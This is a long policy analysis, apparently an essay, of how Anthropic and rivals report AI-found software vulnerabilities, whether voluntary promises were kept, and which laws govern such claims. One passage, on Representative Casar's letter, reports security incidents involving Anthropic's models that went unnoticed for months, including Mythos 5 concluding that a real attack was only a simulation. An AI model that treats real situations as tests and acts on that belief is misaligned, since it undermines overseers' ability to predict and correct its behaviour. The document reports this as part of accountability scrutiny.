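Two or more valid candidates may describe the same flaw, so the auditor has to search the full list for copies of each valid finding. Searching only the sample would miss nearly all duplicates, because if a flaw appears twice on the list and one entry is drawn, the other has only a 1.2% chance of being drawn too. A flaw with two entries is twice as likely to be drawn, so each entry should count as half. If 60 of the 304 valid findings had one copy elsewhere on the list, the total would be 244 + 30 = 274. Each sampled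 candidate represents about 83 on the list, which gives roughly 22,800 distinct flaws instead of 25,300. A flaw that the firms had already confirmed under another entry should count as zero, or it would be included in both totals.

The auditor should also separate new vulnerabilities from those already known publicly and from ordinary bugs. The curl results suggest that this could change the answer more than accounting for duplicates does. To estimate how many flaws are critical, it would be better to draw a separate sample from the candidates the model rated critical, because a general sample might contain only a few.

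The auditor can publish results while every flaw is still secret. These could include the share of findings that were valid and its margin of error, the number in each category, the reasons for rejections, and how often the reproduction steps worked as written. The auditor could also break the totals down by severity and broad type of flaw, but should merge very small groups because they might reveal which project is affected.

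Holding hundreds of unpublished flaws also makes the auditor a target. Attackers stole an API key from METR earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It would be safer for the auditor to work on isolated machines at Anthropic and take away only the results, while keeping control of the random draw and the verdicts. The valid findings would go to maintainers under the usual disclosure deadlines. As each deadline passed, the auditor could publish the finding and its verdict so that outsiders could repeat the test and check the auditor's work.

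## How voluntary reporting promises have been kept

Anthropic published a good deal about Project Glasswing within its own 90-day deadline, but apparently nothing it called the promised report. The project page, to which Anthropic added an announcement on 6 October, mentions no such report, and neither does Garrity's September review, which was based on the dashboard and ledger. A report may exist under another title, but if specialists who follow the programme overlooked it, it did little to inform the public. Whether Anthropic kept its promise therefore depends mostly on what it had published by late May.

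### What came out, and when

| Date (2026) | Publication | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch announcement and technical post | The promise, three fixed flaws, fingerprints of some secret ones |
| 22 May | Initial update, with the dashboard and ledger | Lessons, totals for each stage, 75 serious flaws patched |
| 2 June | Expansion of the programme; technical report on wolfSSL | About 150 more organisations; reproduction steps for one flaw |
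| 6 July | Deadline | No separate report that anyone seems to have noticed |
| 26 August | Revised dashboard and ledger | The first bulk revision since May |
| 2 October | Revised dashboard | New totals, three of which Anthropic later lowered |
| 6 October | New access tiers for security professionals | Results of a survey of partners |
| 8 October | Launch of OSS Scanner | More than 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them reviewed by people |
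| 27 October | Report on five attacks | Descriptions of attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux |
| 2 November | Revised dashboard | 629 patches, and notes on corrected data |
| 16 November | New disclosure deadlines | An admission that some disclosures were overdue |

More than half of these publications came after the deadline. They are evidence of openness, but not of Anthropic reporting on time.

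### Did the May update keep the promise?

On a literal reading, Anthropic kept its promise to report "within 90 days", which set a deadline and allowed an earlier report. The update of 22 May came on day 45 and dealt with all three promised subjects: lessons, fixed vulnerabilities and improvements.

But Anthropic called it "an initial update" and wrote that much more detail would follow once users had installed the patches, which suggests it wasn't the final report. The section on the programme's next steps doesn't mention a July report, though, so Anthropic may have thought it had already met the commitment or expected the dashboard to meet it.

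The update was strongest on lessons. Its main conclusion was that models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them, and it supported this with its own low patch numbers. It advised developers to release fixes sooner and network defenders to install them sooner, while conceding that the advice wasn't new. Anthropic also offered qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview, including the scaffold for scanning code. (The launch announcement had separately promised recommendations written with leading security organisations, on subjects that might include disclosure and automated patching. That promise had no date, and the advice in May was Anthropic's own.)

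The update counted 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched. Although 65 of them had public advisories, the update described only the one in wolfSSL. According to the text that Coopersmith quoted, the dashboard published that day listed 97 patches for flaws of all severities.

Anthropic then stopped updating the figures for a time. By early September the dashboard showed 421 patches, 324 more than in May. If those had arrived at a steady rate between 22 May and the revision of 26 August, maintainers would have fixed about 250 flaws by 6 July, two and a half times the 97 shown publicly. The estimate is rough, partly because the May dashboard covered only Mythos Preview and later versions include other models. Anthropic could have published a new total in July without helping any attacker, and a higher number of patches would have made the programme look better, so neglect or a shortage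 of staff seems a likelier explanation than concealment.

Anthropic could also have named more of the flaws, since by 6 July its usual 45-day wait had ended for all 97, apart from any exceptions. VulnCheck complained on 9 June about the lack of updates to the ledger, but the next bulk revision came eleven weeks later.

"Improvements made" could mean safer software or better ways of working, and the May update included examples of both. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A partner bank had used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But Anthropic chose these examples and gave no comparable figures for the other partners. The increase in Palo Alto Networks' patches may also show only that the company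 found more flaws.

Anthropic therefore met the literal terms of its promise but delivered only part of the substance. The lessons were useful and came early, but the account of fixes covered half the period and was out of date by the day it was due. In flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), Ottenheimer had advised boards to wait until 6 July to reassess the claim. A board that did so would have had essentially the same figures as on 22 May.

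### What "can be disclosed"

It would be difficult to prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because it promised to report only what it learned "that can be disclosed", decided for itself what to omit, and never said how it made that decision. Any gap could equally be due to a partner's wish for confidentiality, an unpatched vulnerability or an unflattering result.

A more precise promise would have solved most of this without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic could have promised to name every flaw patched at least 45 days before the report, and to state the number of exceptions and the reason for each. Outsiders could then have searched public fixes for flaws missing from the list.

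Confidentiality agreements between Anthropic and its partners limited what anyone could report in the first weeks. The partners had asked for the agreements, an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Tech Brew's summary of the article in May. Anthropic then revised its policy so that partners could share findings and good practice with other organisations' security teams, regulators and the public.

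The change removed an obstacle to reporting, but partners still had no duty to publish anything. Mozilla's detailed account of its Firefox bugs shows how much a willing company can disclose. Most of what the public knows about the other partners' findings still comes from totals compiled by Anthropic.

### The partner survey

The fullest of those totals came out on 6 October, twice as long after the launch as Anthropic had promised. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, an article by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical, compared with the roughly 10,000 that Anthropic attributed to partners in May.

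This period closely matches the promised 90 days, so the survey is probably the closest thing to the missing report. The survey is much harder to check than the dashboard. Its 5,500 open-source flaws fit the published totals, because people had reviewed about 6,000 candidates by then and the September dashboard listed 91.4% of reviewed candidates as valid. The 129,000 can't be cross-checked this way, and the article doesn't explain what the partners meant by "verified". Those 129,000 make up about 96% of the flaws in the announcement, so nearly all the outside scrutiny of Glasswing has concerned the other 4%.

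The survey figures also count flaws that partners found, while the promise was about flaws they fixed. Partners can repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer, so they may well have fixed most of these flaws, but the article doesn't give the number fixed.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, since only a limited number of partners answered. That would mean well over 600,000 flaws. The estimate would be reasonable if the partners who answered were typical, but a company with impressive results has more reason to answer than one that found little. Anthropic could test this by publishing how many partners it asked, how many replied and how widely their numbers varied.

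Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress towards its charter, later repeated the figure of 33,000. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that defenders used Claude to find these flaws "before attackers could exploit them". A count of findings can't establish that, because attackers can exploit a flaw until users of the affected software install a fix. Amodei also writes, about the company's progress in general, that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", which is a good argument for publishing the survey's method.

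### How Google and OpenAI report

Anthropic's rivals have reported AI-found flaws differently. In August 2025, Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security at Google, announced 20 flaws in open-source software, the first public batch from the company's AI system, Big Sleep. Google said that the system had found and reproduced each flaw by itself and that a human expert had checked the reports before they went out. Each flaw had an entry in a public tracker, with details to follow.

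*Introducing Aardvark* (2025) reported that OpenAI's system found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in test repositories, and that ten of its discoveries in open-source projects had received CVE identifiers. Its successor, Codex Security, followed in March 2026. In 30 days it had scanned over 1.2 million code changes for its test users and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, but OpenAI listed little more than a dozen CVEs.

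| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 20 flaws (August 2025) | 11,353 critical and high findings (March 2026) | 37,966 candidates and 5,087 reports (November 2026) |
| Human check | An expert, before each report | No figure with the total | Outside firms, for 16.8% of candidates |
| Identifiers | A public tracker entry for each flaw | Ten CVEs for Aardvark, over a dozen for Codex Security | 733 CVEs and GHSAs, 158 of them named |
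| Proof | Details after the disclosure window | Tests in an isolated environment, not included in the announcement | Reproduction steps in many revealed ledger entries |
| Deadline | 90 days, with cuts from 2027 | None by default | 90 days, with cuts from 2027 |

The dates differ too much for the totals to show which system is best, but the forms of reporting can be compared. Google's was the easiest to check, because it covered a small batch of flaws and gave each one a tracker entry that outsiders could follow. OpenAI's total for Codex Security has the same weakness as Anthropic's "thousands" at launch, since readers can't tell how many of the findings a review would confirm. Of the three companies' figures here, only Anthropic's let readers follow findings from candidate to patch. Much of the criticism of Anthropic was possible only because it published those figures.

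### How companies have kept wider promises

Reporting on flaws is a small part of what AI companies have volunteered to do. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring guide and graded each company on what it had disclosed publicly.

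OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average across the sixteen companies was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. These scores partly measure openness, because a company that protects its weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets no credit. This is less of a problem for reporting promises, because the company has promised a public statement. The study recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

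At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025, out of the twenty that had signed up by then. The count does not show whether the companies follow their policies, which is harder to establish than publication.

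Anthropic's web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments lists practices such as testing before release, along with an outside certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has a management process, but not whether a particular vulnerability count is right.

Anthropic is not the only company whose reports have been late or thin. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says that in 2025 Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and that the first version had little detail. The article attributes this to competition, which it predicts will grow as AI approaches human ability.

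Companies can also change promises that become inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Anthropic made the change openly, so people could at least object to it.

Anthropic also extended its disclosure deadlines. Its post of 16 November, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), gave maintainers more time for overdue serious flaws but doesn't state how many flaws this covered. The extension shows that a company can change a voluntary deadline whenever it no longer wants to keep it. Anthropic now promises to start publishing the overdue reports on 1 January 2027. If it also states how many there are, outsiders will be able to check this promise more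 easily than the one it made in April.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. An external auditor with a broad enough scope could check vulnerability counts, but the reported terms don't require one to do so or to publish the result.

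### What makes a company keep its word

When the law doesn't enforce a promise, someone else has to penalise breaking it. Buyers could do this by refusing to pay a premium for Mythos until someone independent had verified the claim, as Ottenheimer's brief advised. But access to Mythos Preview was scarce, and the organisations in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had to meet Anthropic's conditions to get it. Customers competing for access are badly placed to demand better evidence. They may have more influence now that other companies offer capable models for the same work.

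Critics in the press and at security companies have had some visible success, mostly on details. After Ottenheimer questioned the credit line, Carlini explained how the model had found the FreeBSD flaw. Anthropic added the FreeBSD entry to the ledger after Garrity pointed out that it was missing. Garrity also complained in September that bulk updates were infrequent, and the next two revisions came about a month apart. Anthropic may have planned some of these changes anyway.

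Larger complaints have had less effect. Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust, but the ledger didn't change until late August. In November, Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about Garrity's latest criticism and had no answer when it published. The admission about overdue disclosures came a week after Garrity's article, but the post doesn't mention him and attributes the new deadlines to how quickly AI rediscovers flaws.

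Investors could ask for evidence in private, so their influence is hard to observe. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it a reason to avoid claims that might later prove false, but also a reason to publish large numbers.

Legislators have an advantage because companies usually answer them. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic had changed its confidentiality terms the week before, so his letter can't have caused the change, although earlier concern among regulators may have contributed.

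A later exchange shows more clearly how much a company may disclose in response to a letter. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. In its reply two weeks later, the company disclosed that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months, and that in one case Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to the false conclusion that a real attack was part of a simulation.

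Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs but hadn't fully explained which period, models and kinds of test they covered. Without the logs, he argued, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Anthropic had answered his letter with new facts within a fortnight, but without the evidence needed to check them, which a single member of Congress can't compel a company to hand over. He set a new deadline of 15 September and asked whether Anthropic would publish a full technical report like the one OpenAI had published on its own incident.

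That comparison with a rival may be one of the stronger forms of pressure. When Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators into Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In November, Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines three days after Project Zero announced its own cuts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) notes that this put Anthropic ahead of Google's schedule for serious flaws. Three days is too short for one decision to have caused the other, but companies plainly watch each other's standards. However, they can choose to compete on promises that demand little of them. Shorter deadlines put most of the extra work on maintainers, whereas an independent check of a developer's candidates could force it to lower its headline number.

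## What the law already requires developers to report

None of the main laws on AI, software flaws or false claims requires a developer to support a public claim about AI-found vulnerabilities with a list of the flaws, steps to reproduce them or an outside check. The AI laws deal with risks of mass harm, and the vulnerability laws mostly bind the maker of the flawed product. Advertising and securities law come closer because they punish exaggeration, but they let a developer keep its evidence private until a regulator or court demands it.

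### California

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. Anthropic's revenue is well above that threshold.

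California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

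The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

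Finding flaws so that maintainers can fix them is none of these. Helping a human hacker isn't on the list either, unless the model carries out the attack largely by itself. Anthropic could therefore comply by summarising its tests of whether Mythos Preview can attack networks alone, without mentioning how many zero-days the model had found. (Restricting access to partners probably doesn't avoid the duty. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but Glasswing's partners were searching software for flaws.)

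SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. As written, this covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. A false claim that a model can take over power stations unaided could break the rule. The rule less clearly covers the claim of "thousands of zero-days", which describes flaws in other companies' software. A prosecutor might argue that a developer used the number to show how dangerous its model was. Even then, the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could point to its 198 manual reviews and to its admission in April that some of its claims were hard to verify.

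Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, and legislators added the good-faith exception while narrowing the bill.

The rule on redactions is stricter than Anthropic's promise to report what "can be disclosed". In its published documents, a developer may redact trade secrets or material that threatens public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

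California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up a scheme by 1 January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as the first framework in the nation for outside assessments. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because an audit under the scheme's standards would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

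The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling certain audits after that date, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule might have disqualified Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies run a joint business group. But SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law, and AB 1405 appears to concern the same kind. An audit of a vulnerability count would fall outside that definition, since no state law requires the count to be right. CIO Dive notes that companies can already seek independent testing.

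### New York and Illinois

New York's and Illinois's laws follow California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They define catastrophic risk as California does, so they don't require transparency reports to include a count of software flaws either. Neither law was in force on 4 December 2026.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the act will require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incidents usually involve death, injury or large-scale damage, and a newly discovered flaw in somebody else's software doesn't qualify.

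The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will let the New York office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to ask for evidence behind cyber claims without a new statute, although a developer could object that a flaw count has too little to do with catastrophic risk.

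Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

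The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, sets the rules for the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require that they stay on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

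The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the section of the law that contains both the transparency duties and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer used a flaw count to describe such a risk, the auditor could ask to see the evidence for the count. Nothing else in the three state laws comes closer to checking a claim like Anthropic's, and this check would depend on how broadly the auditor read "catastrophic risk".

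The same bill requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". These claims are the developer's summaries of its own risk assessments. The format makes them easier to compare but adds no evidence, so it doesn't provide the verification Anthropic's critics want.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers cyber capabilities more extensively, but most of the information it requires goes to the regulator. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm have further duties, including testing the models, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes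 that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic has signed. Under the safety chapter, signatories must always assess certain risks, including cyber offence, which is not limited to attacks that a model carries out alone. Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report with their evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

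The AI Office could therefore learn a good deal about how well Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws. The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summarised version of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, and may remove sensitive material. Neither the Act nor the code mentions a count of flaws in real software, so even the AI Office might have to ask for the evidence behind such a count.

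Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for giving it misleading information in reply to a formal request, but the Act has no similar rule for their advertising.

| AI law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
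| New York, RAISE Act | The same documents | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same documents, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Training-data summary, and sometimes a summarised risk report | Technical documentation on request, full risk reports, serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

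The three state laws also exempt the confidential reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or rival company can't get them that way.

### Laws about software flaws

Vulnerability laws require more specific information, but usually from the company that made the software rather than the one that found the flaw. Anthropic, for example, found the certificate flaw in software made by wolfSSL.

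Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A maker that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

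Few of the flaws in Anthropic's totals would trigger a report, because the duty depends on evidence of a real attack. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing do not have to be reported. Garrity counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, of which only two had known attacks. The makers of the affected products, not Anthropic, would have to report those two.

An AI developer can also be a software supplier. If Anthropic sells a coding tool to Europeans and attackers exploit a flaw in it, Anthropic must report the flaw like any other supplier.

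More of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, including two provisions that will help people check claims about AI-found flaws. A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will have to tell whoever maintains the component. This wouldn't cover vulnerabilities the maker finds in software that it doesn't use in its products. Makers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including a description, the severity and the affected product. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the fix.

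The publication duty could make public some of the flaws counted in the partner total of 129,000. But it covers only products on the EU market, not a bank's internal systems. It also doesn't require the maker to say who found a flaw or which model helped, so a reader still couldn't add up one developer's findings.

China regulates finders more directly. Rules in force since September 2021 give makers two days to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but only encourage finders to report. Finders generally may not publish a vulnerability until the maker has a fix. They also may not publish tools made for exploiting a flaw, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

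The same rules forbid finders from deliberately exaggerating the danger of a flaw. That is the most direct ban on inflated vulnerability claims in any of these laws, but the rules' other limits make such claims harder to check. For example, a Chinese AI developer couldn't give a foreign auditor the steps to reproduce its undisclosed findings unless the auditor worked for the affected product's maker.

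In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

### Advertising law

Under American advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Its 1984 substantiation policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so evidence found later doesn't excuse them.

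The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the product, the harm a false claim would do and the cost of better proof. A developer that cites support for a claim must have at least that support, so one that writes "tests prove it" must have tests that prove the claim.

This standard treats Anthropic's numbers differently:

- For "thousands" of flaws at launch, Anthropic disclosed both the human reviews behind the number and its own doubts about the ratings, which would make a deception case difficult.
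- For "nearly 3,900" serious flaws in May, it showed the calculation, so readers could see that the number was a projection.
- For 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities in October, it relied on a survey of partners. The word "verified" promises that somebody checked each one, so the FTC could ask who did so and how.

The October claim is the most open to challenge of the three because it comes with the most promised checking but the least explanation. It could still be true, since the partners may hold good records for every flaw.

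Anthropic could also argue that a research post isn't an advertisement. That argument would be weaker for a page that announces a product, gives its price and invites customers to apply.

Even when the law applies, an advertiser must have evidence for its claims but needn't publish it, so the public may never see it. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation, but it normally keeps them confidential. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it typically obtains an order, sometimes with a payment, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

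Competitors can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act. A company such as AISLE would normally have to prove that Anthropic's claim was false or misleading and had harmed its own business. Showing that Anthropic had published too little evidence generally wouldn't be enough, although a lawsuit could force Anthropic to hand over its records.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios described it as a probe over AI safety. Neither account connects the inquiry to vulnerability counts, and an investigation is not evidence that a company broke the law.

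### Securities law

Investors have stronger protection than customers in some respects. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, bans false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The rule applies to private companies raising money. The investor or regulator must show that the company acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly.

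In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A case based on Anthropic's failure to publish a separate report in July would therefore be weak. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had told investors that its model had found 23,019 vulnerabilities without mentioning that people had checked under a tenth of them, but its May update did mention this.

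A company that files confidentially for a public share sale, as Anthropic reportedly did in June, must publish its registration document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. If the document contains a materially false statement, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the company has very few defences.

This gives Anthropic a good reason to check any vulnerability total before putting it in the document. It could also leave the total out, because securities law requires companies to disclose what is material to the investment, and a count of flaws in other people's software may not be material.

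### Cases over exaggerated AI claims

Regulators have brought cases over what companies said their AI could do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles cases about statements made to investors.

| Company | Claim | Regulator's finding or allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | Their investment services used AI in ways they described to clients | The descriptions were false or misleading | Settled for $400,000 together |
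| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | A "robot lawyer" could replace human lawyers | The company hadn't tested whether it performed like one | Settled for $193,000 |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | AI scanners would detect weapons at school entrances | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | Most orders needed human help | An order to stop, with no fine |
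| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Testing on general text showed 53% | An order to keep evidence for future claims |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | People did the work, and almost nothing was automatic | Fraud charges against the founder |

The Workado case comes closest to a dispute over true positive rates. The FTC alleged that the company had built its detector for academic writing but advertised its accuracy figure as applying to text in general. A developer would make the same mistake if it measured how often its model was right on clear memory errors and advertised that rate for every kind of flaw. Anthropic has mostly avoided this by publishing how many candidates the firms reviewed, though it hasn't given separate rates for different kinds of flaw.

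Presto and Nate misrepresented how much work people did. A vulnerability report could mislead in the same way if it called a finding "fully autonomous" when staff had repaired the exploit. But regulators said that people did most of the work in the Presto and Nate cases, and Carlini's account of the FreeBSD flaw describes far less human help than that.

These companies are small compared with Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of their claims were easy to test. For example, anyone can run ordinary text through a detector and count its mistakes. To check a count of undisclosed vulnerabilities, a regulator would need security specialists and access to the candidate vulnerabilities. Most of the cases also ended in settlements, so they offer little guidance on how a court would judge a claim based on a partly checked sample.

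### The gap

As of 4 December 2026, none of the AI laws appeared to have led to a public penalty. This is unsurprising because the New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect and Europe's fining powers were four months old.

| Law | In force on 4 December 2026? | What it requires for a public claim about AI-found flaws | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Nothing, unless the claim is about catastrophic risk and misleading | None known |
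| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, and their schemes are due in 2028 and 2029 | Nothing | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same as SB 53, with an auditor checking compliance | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Evidence about cyber risks, for the regulator | None known |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Partly, with the rest from 11 December 2027 | Nothing from a finder; makers report exploited flaws and will have to publish fixed ones | None known |
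| China's vulnerability rules | Yes | No deliberate exaggeration, and no published exploit tools | Alibaba Cloud's suspension, over late reporting |
| US advertising law | Yes | A reasonable basis before the claim, shown to the FTC on demand | Several AI cases, none over vulnerability counts |
| US securities law | Yes | No false or misleading statements to investors about important facts | Several AI cases, none over vulnerability counts |

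## Whether verified lists and reproduction steps should be mandatory

A legislature that wanted to close this gap could require developers to publish their evidence, file it confidentially, or back up only the claims they choose to make. Each would help answer different questions and cause different problems.

### Three possible rules

All three rules are hypothetical, but each is based on a real example. The publication rule adapts Ottenheimer's advice that buyers should require "reproduction steps and verified, fixed CVEs rather than model-generated finding counts", which he meant as a condition of purchase, not a law.

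The filing rule builds on a clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury and other agencies work with AI companies to validate flaws and coordinate fixes. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't require a public summary.

The claims rule extends the FTC's policy that advertisers need evidence before they make a claim. It would require the company to publish part of that evidence instead of holding it until the FTC asked. The other details in the table are invented for comparison.

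| | Publication rule | Filing rule | Claims rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer reports more than 100 AI-found flaws in a year | A developer's models produce more than 1,000 candidates in a year | A developer publishes a number or comparison about AI-found flaws |
| Contents | A row for each reported flaw, with the maintainer's verdict and reproduction steps | All candidates, including rejected ones, with steps, proof-of-concept files and logs | Definitions, the totals behind each percentage, how many findings people checked and how the developer chose them |
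| Recipient | The public | A regulator or coordinator, which publishes a checked summary | The public, with secret evidence going to an auditor |
| Timing | Within 14 days after each disclosure window closes | Every six months | On the day of the claim |
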